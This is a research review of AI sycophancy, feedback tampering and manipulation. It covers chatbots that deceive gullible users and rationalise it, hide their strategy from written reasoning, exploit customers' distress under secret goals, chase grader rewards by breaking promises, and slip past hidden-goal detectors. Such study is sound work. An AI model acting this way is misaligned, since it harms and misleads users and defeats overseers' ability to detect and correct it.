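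This weakness matters for targeted manipulation, which depends on these individual differences. A simulator could match people's average ratings and still be wrong about who is susceptible and to what. An overly agreeable simulator may fail to penalize manipulation that real users would penalize, but real people may also have weaknesses that no simulator reproduces.

Williams and colleagues answer that their users don't have to be typical, since the chatbot will find even a small susceptible minority. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a developer can't use it to estimate how large the minority is or how much harm it will suffer. *PRISM-X* adds some evidence from real raters. The chatbots that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's preferences became more sycophantic.

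### Whether the models plan around their users

A chatbot can single out gullible users without predicting anyone's reactions. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, KTO reinforced replies that had already received good ratings, and the background information indicated which users were gullible.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by asking one of their trained chatbots to write out private reasoning before each reply. In its reasoning about gameable users, the chatbot often showed a willingness to deceive them, supposedly for their own good. It also sometimes misread the situation to justify a harmful answer. Openly harmful motives were rare. The chatbot had never written such reasoning during training, so the researchers suspect it was rationalizing behaviour it had learned in some other way.

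A model's written reasoning can also omit its strategy. Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to agree with the delusions of trusting users, and its written reasoning rarely explained why it treated these users differently. The model could carry out the strategy without spelling it out, so the absence of manipulative written reasoning is not evidence of honest behaviour.

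Studies of language models' internal workings show that the models form beliefs about their users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to read and overwrite these beliefs. Changing a model's belief about a user's intentions changed whether it refused a request, even when the request stayed the same.

A language model's assumptions about the user also affect how much it flatters them. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues could predict how validating a reply would be from these assumptions, for instance that the user wanted emotional support. They could also make replies more or less sycophantic by altering the model's internal representation of the assumptions. *Social Priors* repeated the prediction part with a different model and found a weaker correlation, 0.31 compared with 0.62.

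Two further studies trace how agreement arises. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) greatly reduced sycophancy, with little loss of factual accuracy, by switching off certain attention heads, which move information between words. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that the prompt alone poorly predicted whether a reasoning model would give in to the user, and that prediction improved by 8 to 18 percentage points as the reasoning went on. Both results could occur without the model comparing possible futures.

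Models can use what they know about a person to pursue a goal. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models secret instructions to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Fourteen followed the instructions, and 12 of those used the customer's distress or money worries as leverage. One told an airline customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund.

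The nine open-source models pushed the chosen option in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal and 54.1% when they had one. The rate rose to 69.3% when the instructions offered points for success and told the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 2.1% in every condition. These models got their goal from instructions, not from training, so the experiment shows that many of them can exploit a person's situation but doesn't show that training on feedback makes them inclined to do so.

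In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether a model acts on beliefs about its evaluator. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, which described the model's grader as rewarding task completion by any means for one copy and honesty for the other. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. If the model only repeated rewarded habits, the two copies would behave about the same.

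They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

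The grader in that experiment was an automated process, and the model only had to predict what it would reward, not influence it. To plan around a human overseer, a model would also have to predict how its actions will change the person's later judgement and choose them for that reason. Højmark and colleagues' method could help test for this. Researchers could give two copies of a chatbot opposite beliefs about whether compliments make people rate more generously, then see whether only the copy that believes they do starts to flatter.

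## Evidence from deployed systems and human participants

Researchers who train their own chatbot can change one thing and retrain it, but those who study a service with millions of users often have only its records, or a few weeks in which they can alter what some people see. To find feedback tampering in such a service, they have to establish whether the system changes people, whether those changes raise its reward, and whether training selected its behaviour for that reason. A system can change people without raising its reward, as when a random feed changed the tastes of simulated users. The changes can also raise its reward even though training did not select the behaviour that caused them, for example if a designer wrote a friendly greeting by hand.

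### Telling changed users from better-liked replies

Suppose a company gives half its users a new assistant for a month. They rate its replies 7 on average, while the other users rate the old assistant's replies 6. People may like the new replies better, the new assistant may have made its users more generous raters, or both. The company could check by showing both groups the same set of replies. If the new assistant's users rate these 6.4 on average and the others rate them 6.0, the new assistant's users have become more generous. If they are just as generous when rating the new assistant's own replies, this accounts for 0.4 of the 1-point gain.

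It is harder to show that training selected for this influence. The company could train another assistant only on ratings from people who had never used either version, so a month of influence couldn't have affected them. If that assistant treated its users differently, influence over regular users may have shaped the first one, but newcomers may also differ from regular users in other ways. Published studies of deployed systems tend to cover only part of this.

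### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

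An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 7 on the primary signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 8. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's combined score is 7 − 2w and the flattering reply's is 5 + 3w. The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 40%, so a small change in the weights near that point can reverse which reply the model learns to give.

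OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The measures in such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to win those ratings by flattery would do well in both training and the trials.

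Over the following weekend, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good.

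The episode is fairly good evidence that training on users' ratings can push a widely used chatbot towards flattery, although OpenAI says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report results for a version trained without the new signal, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. There is no evidence that the model earned better ratings by changing users' opinions or standards. It was live for only a few days, and users can give a compliment a thumbs-up without changing either.

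In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help if users soon tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but it would not help against slower kinds of influence. A user who gradually comes to depend on an assistant's reassurance may report high satisfaction for years.

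### A controlled test at Meta

Meta ran a better-controlled experiment on training with user reactions. It trained three versions of the chatbot that learned to say "bye" too often in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, varying only how much weight training put on predicted "love" reactions. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

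| Weight on predicted "love" | Change in "love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in 1,000 gets a "love", so a 28% increase means about 28 more "loves" per 100,000 messages. Meta's significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. The 9.7% increase is therefore less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

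Because the versions differed only in this weight, the experiment shows that training selected the new behaviour because it was rewarded. The behaviour was mostly a more cheerful tone, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Meta did not measure whether users themselves changed.

The reward model also predicts how real people respond. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of "love" reactions during live tests. A planner could use such a model to choose replies likely to get "love" reactions, but not to predict how a reply would change what people like next month. Meta found that signals such as whether users stay were much harder to predict.

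Meta chose "love" reactions partly because people who give them tend to come back. When the share of "love" reactions on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Meta lists retention, engagement and trust as possible future training signals. Retention, like long-term satisfaction, would reward both a useful assistant and one that made people dependent.

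### Conversations that users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might be undermining people's judgement. An automated tool rated how likely each conversation was to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. For each of these, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential. Severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

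In some cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that people were persecuting them. In other cases, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait.

A single transcript rarely reveals what a person values or does afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They also found some direct evidence of harm. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated and had acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

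Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would choose and can supply the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. Training on either user ratings or the preference model's scores could therefore reward some potentially harmful replies.

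The thumbs-ups don't show that the replies won approval by changing the users. People who want validation may both prompt such replies and rate them generously. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may simply like to defer. Ratings given during a conversation come before its consequences, as the regretful users illustrate, and hindsight ratings address this problem.

In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them. The people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Records like these can't show whether the assistant caused any such increase in trust.

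### Field experiments on social-media feeds

Experiments on feeds can better show whether a deployed system changes people, because researchers can randomly assign users to different feeds and survey them weeks later. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom saw posts newest first instead of in the algorithm's order. Users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

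In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the content some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They detected no effect on eight measures of attitude, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

In the first of these experiments, the algorithm kept people on the platforms longer without a detectable effect on their political attitudes. The extra engagement could therefore have come from choosing posts that suited people as they were, rather than from changing those attitudes.

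These results don't prove that feeds are harmless, for two reasons. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm in the experiment was not the usual one. The participants had also used algorithmic feeds for years, and three months without them might not undo the effects.

A later experiment on X supports the second point. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, assigned nearly 5,000 US users to an algorithmic or newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists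 after the algorithm was turned off. The experiment does not show that the new opinions caused the extra engagement or that X's training selected for those opinions.

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked the feeds of 1,256 X users without the platform's help. Participants installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The result shows that the order of a feed can change people's feelings. Because the researchers chose the ranking, it doesn't show whether changing those feelings helps X's own algorithm meet its objective.

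Long-horizon recommendation and the effect of recommendations on opinions have been tested in separate studies. In 2019, Ie, Jain and colleagues reported live tests on YouTube of a recommender that valued each suggestion by the engagement it would bring over a longer period. It increased engagement compared with a myopic version, but it could have done so by choosing better sequences of videos without changing users' tastes. In 2025, Liu, Hu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site that imitated YouTube. Slanting the recommendations had only limited effects on people's views about policy. The exposure was short, so these experiments provide little evidence about the slow influence that a long horizon would make worthwhile.

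### Assistants with instructions to steer people

Experiments with paid participants can test much stronger influence than a feed exerts. In most of them, researchers tell the assistant what goal to pursue, so the results show how a language model can influence people, but not whether training on feedback would lead it to do so. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues tested on 200 people are an exception, because they were trained on simulated ratings.

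Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants for help with hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts. One assistant tried to benefit the user, another had a hidden objective, and the third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants then rated the options.

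With the hidden objective alone, the odds that a participant rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.24 times as high as with the neutral assistant for decisions about money, and 5.52 times as high for personal conflicts. With the tactics added, these ratios were 7.96 and 5.71, but Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tactics made the assistant more effective overall.

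Odds ratios can sound larger than the changes in probability they describe. An odds ratio of 5.24 would raise the share of people who preferred the promoted option from 10% with a neutral assistant to about 37%, or from 30% to about 69%. The outcome is also a rating rather than a purchase, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The influence was just as strong when participants were told that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome, so disclosing a motive may not protect people much. Human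 advisers with an incentive to persuade were significantly less effective than the chatbots.

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards.

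Participants could then act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

| Topic | Strengthened opinion | Reversed opinion | Agreed to act | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | both AI conditions above cards | both AI conditions above cards | both AI conditions above cards | none |
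| Finance | tactics above goal alone, and both above cards | both AI conditions above cards | none | both AI conditions above cards |
| Health | goal alone below cards | tactics above goal alone and cards | none | none |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they gave it only the goal. The two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions, so a developer who counted manipulative replies would have misjudged how much each version influenced people. The comparison is less certain for finance and health because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments.

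Participants tended to change their opinions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other people or groups. These correlations are hard to interpret because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The outcomes also include the effects of ordinary argument, so a changed opinion in this study does not prove manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two.

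People may not punish manipulation even when they see it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presented 34 participants with pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair was manipulative. Participants readily noticed commercial bias and intrusions on privacy but often missed flattery or took it for normal politeness. Most resisted the manipulation they recognized, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to estimate how common such preferences are. If people with these preferences also give ratings, training will reward replies that the majority would object to.

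Few experiments check whether the influence lasts. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report effects on 120 participants a week later, strongest for replies that invoked authority. This is weak evidence because they measured persistence with an index derived from their own model of how influence spreads. They also report an effect size of 0.41, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.19.

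### Tracing manipulation to its source

Someone outside the company running an assistant usually has to judge from the conversation alone whether the assistant is pursuing a goal. Jiang and colleagues tested how well this works on customer-service assistants with secret instructions. They collected 619,600 replies to invented customers, so their data cover what the assistants wrote but not how real customers would have reacted.

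To test whether assistants singled out vulnerable people, researchers paired each message with a control that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer said money was extremely tight, and the other said it was not an issue. Suppose the secret goal raises the share of replies that exploit this information from 2% to 20% for poor customers and from 2% to 10% for the others. The targeting effect is then (20 − 2) − (10 − 2) = 10 percentage points.

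In nine open-source models with an openly worded goal, the measured effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious customers. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who knew a lot. When the instructions also told the models to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, they promoted the chosen option less often but still targeted customers short of money.

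Secret goals were very hard to detect when the assistant had to hide them. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a reply that pushed an option came from an assistant with a secret goal or from one that favoured the option on its own. Given one reply of each kind, the detectors scored the right one higher about 95% of the time when the goal was openly worded, but only 53% to 61% of the time when the assistant had to hide it, where guessing would give 50%. Two people who judged 50 of the hidden cases were right 56% and 66% of the time.

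Detectors that had also trained on examples of hidden goals did much better, reaching 84% on models they had not seen before. Researchers can easily produce such examples when the goal is a sentence in the instructions, because they can compare results with and without that sentence. They can't do this when a model learned its goal from feedback, so an investigator would need access to the training process or a second model trained on different feedback.
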